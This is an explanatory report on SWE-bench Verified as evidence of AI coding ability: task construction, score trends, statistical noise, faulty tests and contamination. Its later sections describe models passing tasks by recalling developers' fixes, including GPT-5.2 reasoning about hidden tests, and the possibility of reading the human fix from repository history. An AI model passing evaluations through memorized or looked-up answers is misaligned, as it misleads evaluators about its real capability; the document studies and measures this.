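# Software-engineering benchmarks as evidence for general AI capability and timeline forecasts

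## How do GitHub-issue benchmarks work, and what have AI systems scored on them?

A software-engineering benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. The best known is SWE-bench, which a group at Princeton University and the University of Chicago published in October 2023. Each task is a real problem that someone reported in a public software project. An AI system solves the task if its change to the code passes the project's own tests, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves. AI companies quote scores on SWE-bench and its descendants when they release models. Forecasters use the same scores as evidence about when AI might take over programming, then AI research, and eventually become transformative, meaning that it would affect the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

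### From bug report to patch

GitHub is a website that hosts millions of repositories, many of them public. A repository stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. To report a bug or request a feature, a user writes an issue, which is a titled message to the people who maintain the project. Someone then writes a patch, which lists the lines of code to remove and add, and submits it in a pull request. The maintainers discuss the pull request and, if they are satisfied, merge it into the repository.

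Most mature projects also contain unit tests, which are small programs that run one piece of the software on a known input and check the output. A unit test for an addition function might give it 2 and 3 and fail unless it returns 5. Programmers who fix a bug often add a test for it in the same pull request, to catch the bug if it returns. Such a test fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code, so a benchmark can reuse it to check whether an AI system has fixed the bug.

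### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives a clear example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that kernS, a function that turns a typed formula into an algebraic expression, crashed on the formula (2*x)/(x-1). The issue included a few lines of code that reproduce the crash, along with the error message, which showed that the function had used a variable called kern before giving it a value.

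The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the repository from before the human fix. It does not receive the gold patch, the change the human developers merged, or the tests that came with it. Today the model usually works inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools and instructions and runs it in a loop. The model searches and reads files, runs the code, makes an edit, checks the result and tries again. When it stops, the scaffold submits the model's edits as a patch.

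Grading is automatic. A program applies the patch to the repository and runs two groups of tests:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on the human fix. In the SymPy task, the new test checks that kernS turns the troublesome formula into the right expression.
- Pass-to-pass tests passed before the fix and must still pass after it. They catch patches that mend one thing and break another.

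The task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes. Nobody reads the code. Companies quote the resolution rate, which is the share of tasks that a system resolves.

This scheme accepts any solution that passes the tests, even if it looks nothing like the gold patch. But the tests can reject correct solutions. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user reported that a function ignored its "copy" setting. The hidden test passes only if the code issues a deprecation warning with the exact wording that developers agreed on in the pull request discussion. The issue doesn't mention a warning and the model can't see that discussion, so it could fix the function correctly and still fail.

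### Building the task set

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) draws its 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python repositories. The researchers first kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix, and kept only the cases where the software installed and ran and at least one test went from failing to passing.

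The average issue is 195 words long and comes from a codebase of some 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The gold patch changes an average of about 33 lines in 1.7 files. Since the edit is usually short, much of the difficulty is in finding the right place to make it in a large, unfamiliar codebase.

Tasks like the scikit-learn one got into the benchmark because no one inspected individual tasks as the pipeline ran. In 2024 OpenAI, working with the benchmark's creators, hired 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers reviewed each task and rated the severity of two possible defects from 0 to 3: an issue too vague to act on, and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either defect. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair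 tests. Counting other defects as well, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, keeping as many of the hard tasks as possible and choosing the rest at random. This subset is SWE-bench Verified, and "the score" below means the score on it unless another version is named. The reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45.

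The change of task set alone roughly doubled the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified, in the best scaffold OpenAI tried. Part of the increase came from Verified's easier mix of tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, which fits OpenAI's explanation that the review had removed impossible tasks at every difficulty level.

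### The scores since 2023

In the first published results, Claude 2 did best of the models that Jimenez and colleagues tested, resolving 1.96% of the original 2,294 tasks. A text-search program picked files that seemed relevant, and Claude 2 had to write its patch from those without running any code. Fewer than half of its patches could be applied to the code at all. When the researchers instead gave it the files that the human fix had changed, it resolved 4.8%.

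Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives later, dated scores for several 2025 models. The highest scores come from two system cards, documents in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first, *System Card* (2026), covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released. The second, from June 2026, covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and its figure below is taken from Agentpedia, a site that summarises model releases.

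| Date | Model | Score | Task set | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | 1.96% | original, 2,294 tasks | Jimenez and colleagues |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% | Verified | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.8% | Verified | Stanford HAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | Verified | Stanford HAI |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | Verified | Anthropic |
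| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | Verified | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | Verified | Anthropic |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | Verified | Anthropic, via Agentpedia |

The first row's score comes from a different, harder set of tasks, so the rise from 2% to 95% overstates the gain on any one test. The highest scores are also developers' own measurements. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) noted in April that Anthropic had produced all the Mythos Preview figures and that nobody had independently verified them.

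The series of SWE-bench Verified scores may be near its end. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reviewed 57 model cards for leading models and dated the last one with a Verified score to April 2026. That date is slightly too early, since Anthropic's June card has a section on Verified. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covered three other versions of SWE-bench but not Verified. OpenAI had already stopped recommending the benchmark in February, after an audit found faulty tests and signs of memorised solutions.

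One widely read figure does not fit the table. The summary page of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year, but raw scores in 2025 topped out at around 80%. According to the technical chapter, the "close to 100%" figure is the year's best result as a percentage of a human baseline, which the summary page omits. Some 25 pages later, the same chapter gives the actual leading score as of February 2026, which is 76.8%. Anyone who reads "near 100%" as the share of tasks resolved will think the benchmark was finished about half a year before any developer reported a score above 90%.

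But Anthropic reported 80.9% on the same benchmark for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that scored 76.8%.

### Reading a difference between two scores

The four-point difference mostly shows that a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. Stanford HAI took its figure from a list in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and little else. The official SWE-bench site keeps this list so that people can compare models alone. Its main leaderboard admits any system, including some that produce several candidate patches and review them before submitting one. Even on the minimal-scaffold list, results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold are not necessarily comparable, because the way models issue commands changed between them.

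Scaffold effects can be much larger than four points. Brand and Denain (2025) collected several cases in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% in an ordinary scaffold and 70.2% in a custom one. GPT-4o went from 23% to 33.2% with a change of scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with others. Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools in Epoch's scaffold. Each such failure counted as an unresolved task, so the resulting low scores are weak evidence of how well those models repair software.

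In February 2026, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its scaffold, its test environments and its limits on how much text a model may process. When it re-ran the key models, their scores rose significantly, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the models had not changed. Epoch's default chart now leaves out all results from before the upgrade. This is sensible, since a line drawn across both periods would show a jump in February 2026 caused by the upgrade.

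Evaluators also differ in how many tasks they run. Epoch uses 484 of the 500, because 16 do not run reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This matters less, because even a model that solved all of Epoch's 484 tasks and failed the other 16 would score only 3.2 points lower on the full set. Epoch expects the real effect to be far smaller.

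Chance also affects scores. If the 500 tasks stand in for a much larger pool of similar GitHub issues, a different sample of 500 would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is the usual measure of this variation, where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, it is about 1.8 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points to either side. Two models tested on separate samples would need to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

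All models attempt the same 500 tasks, so two models can be compared more precisely by counting only the tasks that one resolves and the other fails. The remaining tasks don't show which model is better. If model A alone resolves b tasks and model B alone resolves c, the gap between b and c has to exceed roughly 1.96 × √(b + c) to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Models ranked next to each other near the top of the leaderboard typically differ on about 61 tasks, in which case one has to be ahead by about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points.

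Liu, Liu and colleagues applied this test to the public leaderboard in *Coding Agents Have Converged* (September 2026). The top two entries had each resolved 396 of the 500 tasks (79.2%). Among the top thirty, the median gap between neighbours was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly. The lowest p-value was 0.545, compared with the conventional threshold of 0.05. The top ten had all resolved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed only on the other 164. Where two leading systems had different scores, the higher-scoring one had resolved almost every task that the lower-scoring one had.

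Liu and colleagues also ran the statistical test on the original benchmark of 2,294 tasks, where entries ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, and it separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. The test can therefore detect differences, and the problem on Verified is that the top scores are too close together. They estimate that separating the typical pair of close neighbours among the leaders would take about 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

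In their data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears on the leaderboard in nine scaffolds, with scores that range over 29.8 points, while the top thirty scores span 8.8 points. One pair of scaffolds swapped rank when the model changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o, so subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct for the scaffold. Teams chose what to submit, and a team with a good scaffold may also have put in more effort. The effects could therefore be smaller in a controlled experiment, though it would be surprising if they vanished.

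Other analyses also find that the leading models on Verified are hard to rank, but they differ on which models to count as tied. Dong and colleagues found that the top ten scores spanned 19.2 points in September 2024 and 3.6 points two years later, when they could not statistically separate any two of the ten. The smallest gap their method would usually detect is about 6.3 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examines the winner's curse, in which the top score on a crowded leaderboard is on average a little too high because the leader has probably had some luck. It lowers the top Verified score by about 1.1 points and finds that between 13 and 29 models might deserve first place, depending on how cautious the analysis is.

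The choice of projects also affects the scores. Django, a framework for building websites, supplies nearly half of the 500 tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) recalculates the scores with each repository counting equally. Of the 45 pairs within the top ten, the gap between the two entries changed by at least 2 points in 31 pairs and by at least 5 points in seven. A ranking that depends on how much weight Django gets is weak evidence that one model is a better programmer than another.

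None of this means that the large score changes in the table are illusory. The leaderboard entries that Liu and colleagues studied end in 2025, before the 2026 jump. The score rose by 13.1 points, or about 65 tasks, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. That is more than six standard errors, too large to be chance, although the scaffold or prior exposure to the tasks might explain part of it. The 0.1-point fall from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, however, doesn't show which is better. As a rough rule, a gap of 1 or 2 points between two systems deserves no weight, and a gap of 5 deserves some if the scaffold and task list were the same. If they differed, even a 10-point gap may reflect those differences.

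### Why forecasters watch these scores

These benchmarks attract interest beyond software because coding is a large part of AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. People at AI companies write programs to prepare data, run training and measure the results, and a system that could take over much of that programming might speed up the development of its own successors. OpenAI had a concern of this kind when it commissioned the review that produced Verified. It was using SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether its models could act autonomously, as part of its framework for tracking catastrophic risks. People outside the companies use the scores to forecast AI timelines. Within hours of the Mythos Preview card's release, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted the rise from 80.8% to 93.9% into an increase in time horizon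 from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes half the time. The same commenter warned that without knowing the highest score the benchmark really allows, "the derived time horizons could really be anything".

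## What could an AI do if it resolved nearly every task?

An AI that resolved nearly every task in SWE-bench Verified could probably fix small, clearly described bugs in popular Python projects without help. Faulty tests and remembered solutions make some scores doubtful, but even a perfect score without these problems would be limited evidence of ability beyond this kind of task.

### What the tasks involve

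In June 2025 Brand and Denain reported that 87% of the 500 tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Django and four other projects supply over 80% of the tasks. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

The fixes are small. Raykar's *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* gives a median of four lines of code. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, classifies 86.2% of the tasks as single-file changes.

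The selection process explains much of this. Keeping only pull requests that changed the project's tests favoured small, isolated bugs, and OpenAI's review then removed the vague issues. Engineers often get vague requests and have to find out what the person wants, but the benchmark contains little of that work. Some issues also suggest a fix, which Brand and Denain don't consider a flaw because many projects ask for one in bug reports.

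### How a 90% score can leave out the longer tasks

The time estimates from OpenAI's reviewers assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. The table below groups the tasks by those estimates. Brand and Denain calculated how many lines the human fixes changed on average. The task counts and model results come from the *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026) of Vals AI, a company that tests AI models and runs all of them with the same command-line tool. Vals AI counts 194 tasks in the quickest group, two fewer than OpenAI.

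| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed | Claude Opus 4.6 resolved | Claude Opus 5 resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 (39%) | 5 | 90% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 (52%) | 14 | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 (8%) | 50 | 43% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 (under 1%) | not given | 33% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | | 78.2% | 97.0% |

The first two rows add up to 455 tasks. A system that solved all of these and nothing longer would score 455/500, or 91%. So a score of 90% doesn't, by itself, show that a system can do anything that would take an engineer more than an hour. A system that scores 95% has resolved 475 tasks, including at least 20 of the 45 longer ones. At 97%, the minimum is 30.

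Counting tasks also understates the share of the work in long tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) converted the four time bands into typical times of 3.9 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours. By those figures, the 500 tasks take about 250 hours, and the 45 longest account for 43% of that time. A system that solved all but those 45 would score 91% but do only 57% of the work.

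These estimates are rough. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, timed engineers on six of the tasks. The four estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours. METR's engineers may have taken longer partly because they didn't know the code, whereas the estimates are for engineers with some familiarity with it. Brand and Denain point out that six tasks are only about 1% of the benchmark, which is too few for a firm conclusion. But if many of the "under 15 minutes" tasks take a newcomer half an hour or more, an AI that scores 90% is completing somewhat longer work than the labels suggest.

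Actual models have solved some long tasks while still failing shorter ones. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 43% of the one-to-four-hour tasks but failed a quarter of those taking 15 minutes to an hour. GLM 5.3 Flash, which scored 92% overall in Vals AI's tests, resolved 83% of the one-to-four-hour tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved all of the one-to-four-hour tasks but only 95% of those taking 15 minutes to an hour, so its remaining failures probably have causes other than length, such as faulty tests.

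The leading models can therefore handle the longest tasks that the benchmark includes in any number, but it has few of these, and only three tasks have estimates above four hours. A system that failed half of all tasks that long would still solve all three about one time in eight, so a perfect result on them is very weak evidence that a model could do a day's work, let alone a month's.

### Solving 90% of tasks, or one task 90% of the time

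A 90% score on a 500-task benchmark could come from a system that solves the same 450 tasks on every run and never solves the other 50, or from one that has a 90% chance of solving each task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that accuracy scores in general don't distinguish predictable failure on certain tasks from random failure at the same rate. A user would notice the difference when retrying a failed task, which would usually work with the second system but never with the first.

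To tell such systems apart, researchers run them several times on the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models ten times on SWE-bench Verified in each of several set-ups. They calculated three figures:

- Pass@1 is the average chance of solving a task in one try.
- Pass@k is the chance of solving it at least once in k tries.
- Pass^k is the chance of solving it in all k tries.

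Pass^k is the chance that k runs of a task, picked at random, all succeeded, averaged over all the tasks. If a model solved a task in c of its m runs, that chance is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a task solved in eight runs out of ten, that chance is only 22% when k is 5.

Devstral-2, a coding model from the French company Mistral, had a pass@1 of 63.5%. It solved 76.2% of tasks at least once in five tries and 49.1% in all five. If each try at each task had an independent 63.5% chance of success, it would have solved only about 10% of tasks in all five (0.635⁵). Devstral-2 is therefore closer to the system that solves the same tasks every time. It solved about half the tasks in every try and about a quarter in none, and its results on the rest varied between tries.

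Other models are less consistent. Kimi K3 scored 93.4% on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found that Kimi K3 succeeded at least once in 20 tries on 93.9% of 507 business-workflow tasks, but succeeded in all 20 on only 17.6%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 20 on 46.9%, although it ranked only fifth on single-try score, at 58.3%. These tasks aren't GitHub issues, so the figures can't be applied to SWE-bench, but they show that succeeding at least once in many tries is weak evidence of reliability.

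A newer model can also solve more coding tasks than another while solving fewer of them consistently. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran each model five times on a harder set of tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Opus 5.5 would suit someone who can check several attempts and keep the best, while Astra would suit someone who needs the first attempt to be right.

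### Ten steps in a row

Reliability matters most when each step of a job depends on the one before. Suppose a project has ten steps, an AI has a 90% chance of getting each one right, and a single failure ruins the project. If the failures are independent, its chance of finishing is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With a 97% chance at each step, its chance of finishing rises to about 74%. To finish nine such projects out of ten, the AI would need to get each step right about 99% of the time.

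SWE-bench doesn't test how well a model can build on code that contains its own earlier mistakes, because each task starts from a fresh copy of code that people wrote.

The 35% figure assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Without independence, ten steps with a 90% chance each could all succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time. The chance is higher than 35% if failures are concentrated in a minority of projects, or if the AI can notice its mistakes. If it caught every failed step and could retry it once with the same 90% chance, its success rate would rise to 99% per step and about 90% for the project. But an undetected mistake can make every later step harder. A patch might pass its tests and still leave a bug in code that the next nine patches rely on, in which case the true figure could be well below 35%.

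In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant chance of failure for each minute of human working time explained METR's results for AI agents on 170 software, research and reasoning tasks fairly well. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a system that succeeds 90% of the time on half-day tasks would succeed 81% of the time on full-day tasks. Ord took the fit as a hint that the agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

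People did better than the same model predicts. About half succeeded on tasks that take an hour and a half, so the model predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. They may have been better at correcting their own errors, though Ord notes that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve. The best AI model in his data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so his results can't establish how well current agents correct their own errors.

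### Is there a human score to compare with?

There doesn't seem to be a published trial in which engineers attempted all 500 tasks, or a large sample of them, under the benchmark's rules. OpenAI's reviewers estimated how long the tasks would take but didn't solve them. Those estimates are for an engineer who can work out the solution, and OpenAI expected a typical engineer to score below 100%.

Other human figures exist, but they measure something else or are hard to trust. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) uses a human baseline of 68%, but this concerns whether maintainers would accept the human patches, not how many tasks an engineer could solve. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists human performance as about 87% with 15 minutes per task, without a citation beside the figure. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI's reviewers thought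 only 39% of the tasks would take less than 15 minutes. The AI Index chart that turned a raw score of around 80% into "close to 100%" implies a human baseline of about 80%. Such a number means little unless we know who the engineers were, how well they knew the code and how long they had.

A proper trial wouldn't be very expensive. If the 500 tasks amount to about 250 hours of work, one engineer could attempt them all in a little over six weeks, plus the time to learn the 12 codebases. Several engineers would be better, since one person's score would be weak evidence about engineers in general.

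### Two readings of a 95% score

The more ambitious reading of a near-perfect score appears on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events. The background text to Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* describes such a system as able to read unfamiliar codebases reliably, find bugs and write patches that span several files, "approaching or surpassing strong human-engineer performance on day-to-day bug-fixing". Traders gave an 82% chance that an AI would first reach 95% in 2026, and by September of that year seven models had reached that score in Vals AI's tests. But the traders were betting on the date, so their odds don't support the background text's claim about what a 95% score means.

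Brand and Denain took a narrower view in 2025, writing that saturation would be strong evidence that models can fix small to medium issues in Python repositories on their own. Human engineers could then concentrate on work the benchmark leaves out, such as system design and new features.

The tasks support the narrower reading, though Manifold's description is partly right. *One to More, More to One* counts about 69 tasks that need changes to more than one file, and a system that scores 95% must have resolved at least 44 of them. But the codebases are hardly unfamiliar, since they are popular public projects that models have very probably seen in training. One run per task can't show that a system is reliable. Without a human score, we can't tell whether a strong engineer would score above or below 95%.

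Even on the narrower reading, the AI would be useful. In Vals AI's tests, Claude Opus 5 averaged just under ten minutes and $1.29 per task. A team with a long list of clear, testable bugs in a mature Python project could hand most of them to such a system, if its performance carried over to their code. Someone would still have to decide which bugs matter, describe them clearly and check the fixes. Raykar, who builds software with AI agents, writes that a score of 80% doesn't mean Claude can do 80% of what he gives it on the first attempt. He considers the most valuable parts of the job to be working out with product owners what to build and then writing code that is secure and easy to maintain, neither of which is required to pass the benchmark's tests.

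## How much of a high score comes from faulty tests and remembered solutions?

Faulty tests that reject correct patches lower a model's score, while remembering the human fix can raise it. Each effect can amount to ten points or more on SWE-bench Verified. The two overlap because remembering the fix helps most on tasks whose tests require something the issue doesn't mention.

### OpenAI's audit of the hard tasks

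In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It describes an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 separate runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If any of them flagged a defect, another team checked it.

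The engineers found serious defects in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI considered these extremely difficult or impossible to solve, even for the most capable model or person. In 49 of them (35.5% of the 138), the tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing the fix. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests were too wide, checking for features that weren't requested in the issue. The other seven had assorted problems.

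The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code for errors, and its pyreverse tool draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user asked for pyreverse to read type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The developers put part of their fix in a new function called get_annotation, and the hidden tests import that function by name, which doesn't appear in the issue. A model could make pyreverse display type hints correctly and still fail if it didn't use the same name, because Python would stop with an import error before running any test in the file.

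In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. SymPy's function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user noticed that it missed the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues with the function. The hidden tests cover all three, but the model is told only about the missing solution. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

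### The ceiling this implies

The 82 defective tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, so a system that failed all of them and solved every other task would score 83.6%. This calculation treats the 362 tasks outside the audit as sound. That is reasonable here because o3 solved them consistently, so their tests must accept some patches, though not necessarily good ones.

Brand and Denain had made a lower estimate in June 2025. They found 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, examined 40 of them and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. If that rate held for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two entries had solved, the figure would be 10%, so they put the true figure between 5% and 10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and still gives this range on its page about it.

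OpenAI's figure of 16.4% is higher than Brand and Denain's 6% partly because OpenAI started from more suspect tasks (138, compared with 85) and partly because it found defects in a larger share of them (59.4%, compared with 35%). These differences matter about equally. Applying OpenAI's rate to Brand and Denain's 85 tasks gives about 50 invalid tasks, or 10% of the benchmark, and applying Brand and Denain's rate to OpenAI's 138 tasks gives about 48, or just under 10%.

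OpenAI's more thorough review is a likelier explanation for the gap between the two rates than leniency by Brand and Denain. They say they were deliberately strict, and they even counted a task as invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours while the tests also checked negative minutes. OpenAI had at least six people read each task and followed up on every flag, which would catch defects that one or two readers miss. OpenAI also included tasks that o3 solved some of the time. A task that depends on an unstated function name might be one of these, because the model would pass whenever it guessed the name.

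### How can a system score more than 83.6%?

When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was less than three points below the implied ceiling. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. The commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* who converted that score into a time horizon had been unsure that 93.9% was possible.

Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means it passed about 470 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found defective. Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of them to reach the 97.0% that Vals AI measured. That score is also above the ceiling of 90% to 95% that follows from Brand and Denain's estimate.

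A model can evidently pass some defective tasks by guessing what the developers wanted, which takes skill. OpenAI concedes that a model might think of creating a function called get_annotation. A careful programmer who opened nthroot_mod to fix one fault might also notice the others.

But a model can also pass because it has memorized details of the developers' solution. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One was django-14725, where the tests require a new parameter, edit_only, that the issue doesn't explicitly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which matches Django's release notes. It then decided to implement the parameter because it expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour.

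The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points. OpenAI published the reasoning for only one of them, so we can't tell how many GPT-5.2 passed from memory and how many by guessing well. A system that passed the same 31 and all 418 tasks outside the defective group would score 89.8%.

A system can also look up the answer during the test. The files it receives may include the human fix unless the people running the benchmark delete the repository's later history. To prevent this, Epoch AI removes all history after the date of the issue and blocks network access.

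A model could therefore rise from 75% to 80% by passing more sound tasks alone, but to rise from 85% to 95% it has to pass many defective ones. Unless we know how it passed those, we can't treat the second rise as evidence of a similar gain in the ability to repair software.

### Can models recite the fixes?

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each benchmark task, GPT-5 received the issue, the gold patch and the tests, then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task. It could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information each answer contained. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

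All three models could recite parts of the benchmark:

- GPT-5.2 received a task number and a fragment of an issue about a needless database query in Django. It named the right file and function and wrote out the condition that the developers had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a task number and a brief description of a problem in Astropy, an astronomy library. It gave the file and function and quoted a comment from the original code word for word.
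- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task number. It described the fault, which allowed a stray line break at the end of a username, and reproduced the developers' change down to the line numbers.

These examples are hard to explain unless the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. But OpenAI didn't publish a rate, so we can't tell from the examples whether a model memorized ten solutions or several hundred.

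Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to estimate how often models recall benchmark tasks. They gave each model a task number and a small part of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round. After each round, human experts checked whether the model had produced correct details that it hadn't yet been shown. Every model they tested showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced details of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is more convincing, because the 65% includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it can sometimes work out from the issue.

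A model that can recite a fix might still have solved the task without having seen it, so Anthropic looked for signs of memory in the patches that its models submitted. *Benchmark Contamination*, a web page that summarises the Mythos Preview system card, describes how a Claude model compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that it came from memory. The Claude model counted identical code and distinctive comments as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would have produced. According to a companion page on SWE-bench, Anthropic then removed every task on which any of the compared models had been flagged, and recalculated all the scores.

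*Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Mythos Preview's gains held at every threshold, so copied patches are unlikely to account for the whole 13-point rise over Claude Opus 4.6. However, the method looks for similar text, so it could miss a model that remembers what a fix has to do and writes it differently, as GPT-5.2 may have done with edit_only.

### Remembering a fix or knowing the project

A programmer who has worked on Django for years can often tell from a bug report which file to open. That familiarity helps with new Django bugs too, but it wouldn't help much with a company's private code. Remembering a particular fix helps only with the bug it fixed. A model's benchmark score can reflect both familiarity and remembered fixes, which have different implications for how the model will do elsewhere.

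In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) looked for signs of remembered solutions. They gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, with no access to the code, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 245 issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, the abstract gives a best result of 53%, although the paper's chart shows 56%. After the researchers excluded issues that mention a file path, the chart still shows a gap, with o3 at 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

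This shows that the models were unusually familiar with the benchmark's projects or had memorized its tasks, but not which. Some of the gap might also arise because a very large project such as PyTorch has more files to choose from. To separate memorization of tasks from familiarity with projects, Liang and colleagues also collected 217 newer issues from the benchmark's own 12 projects. A model that is familiar with Django but hasn't memorized the tasks should do about as well on new Django issues as on old ones.

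The paper gives two conflicting sets of results for the newer issues. Its text reports accuracies of 50% to 68%, which would mean that much of the advantage carries over to new issues and so reflects familiarity with the projects. Its chart shows 43% to 59%, about the same as for the outside projects, which would suggest that the advantage comes from memory of the individual tasks.

In a second experiment, which gave clearer results, the researchers deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the model's five-token sequences also appeared in the human version (a token is a word or part of a word). For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. Knowing a project well should help with both its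 old and new issues, so the fall from 34.9% to 18.2% suggests that the model remembered particular pieces of code.

In a third test, the models saw only the code just before each change and had to continue it. They exactly reproduced at least one changed section in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks. These figures are harder to interpret because the typical fix is only about four lines long, so a good programmer would sometimes write identical text, and the paper doesn't report the same test on new issues for comparison.

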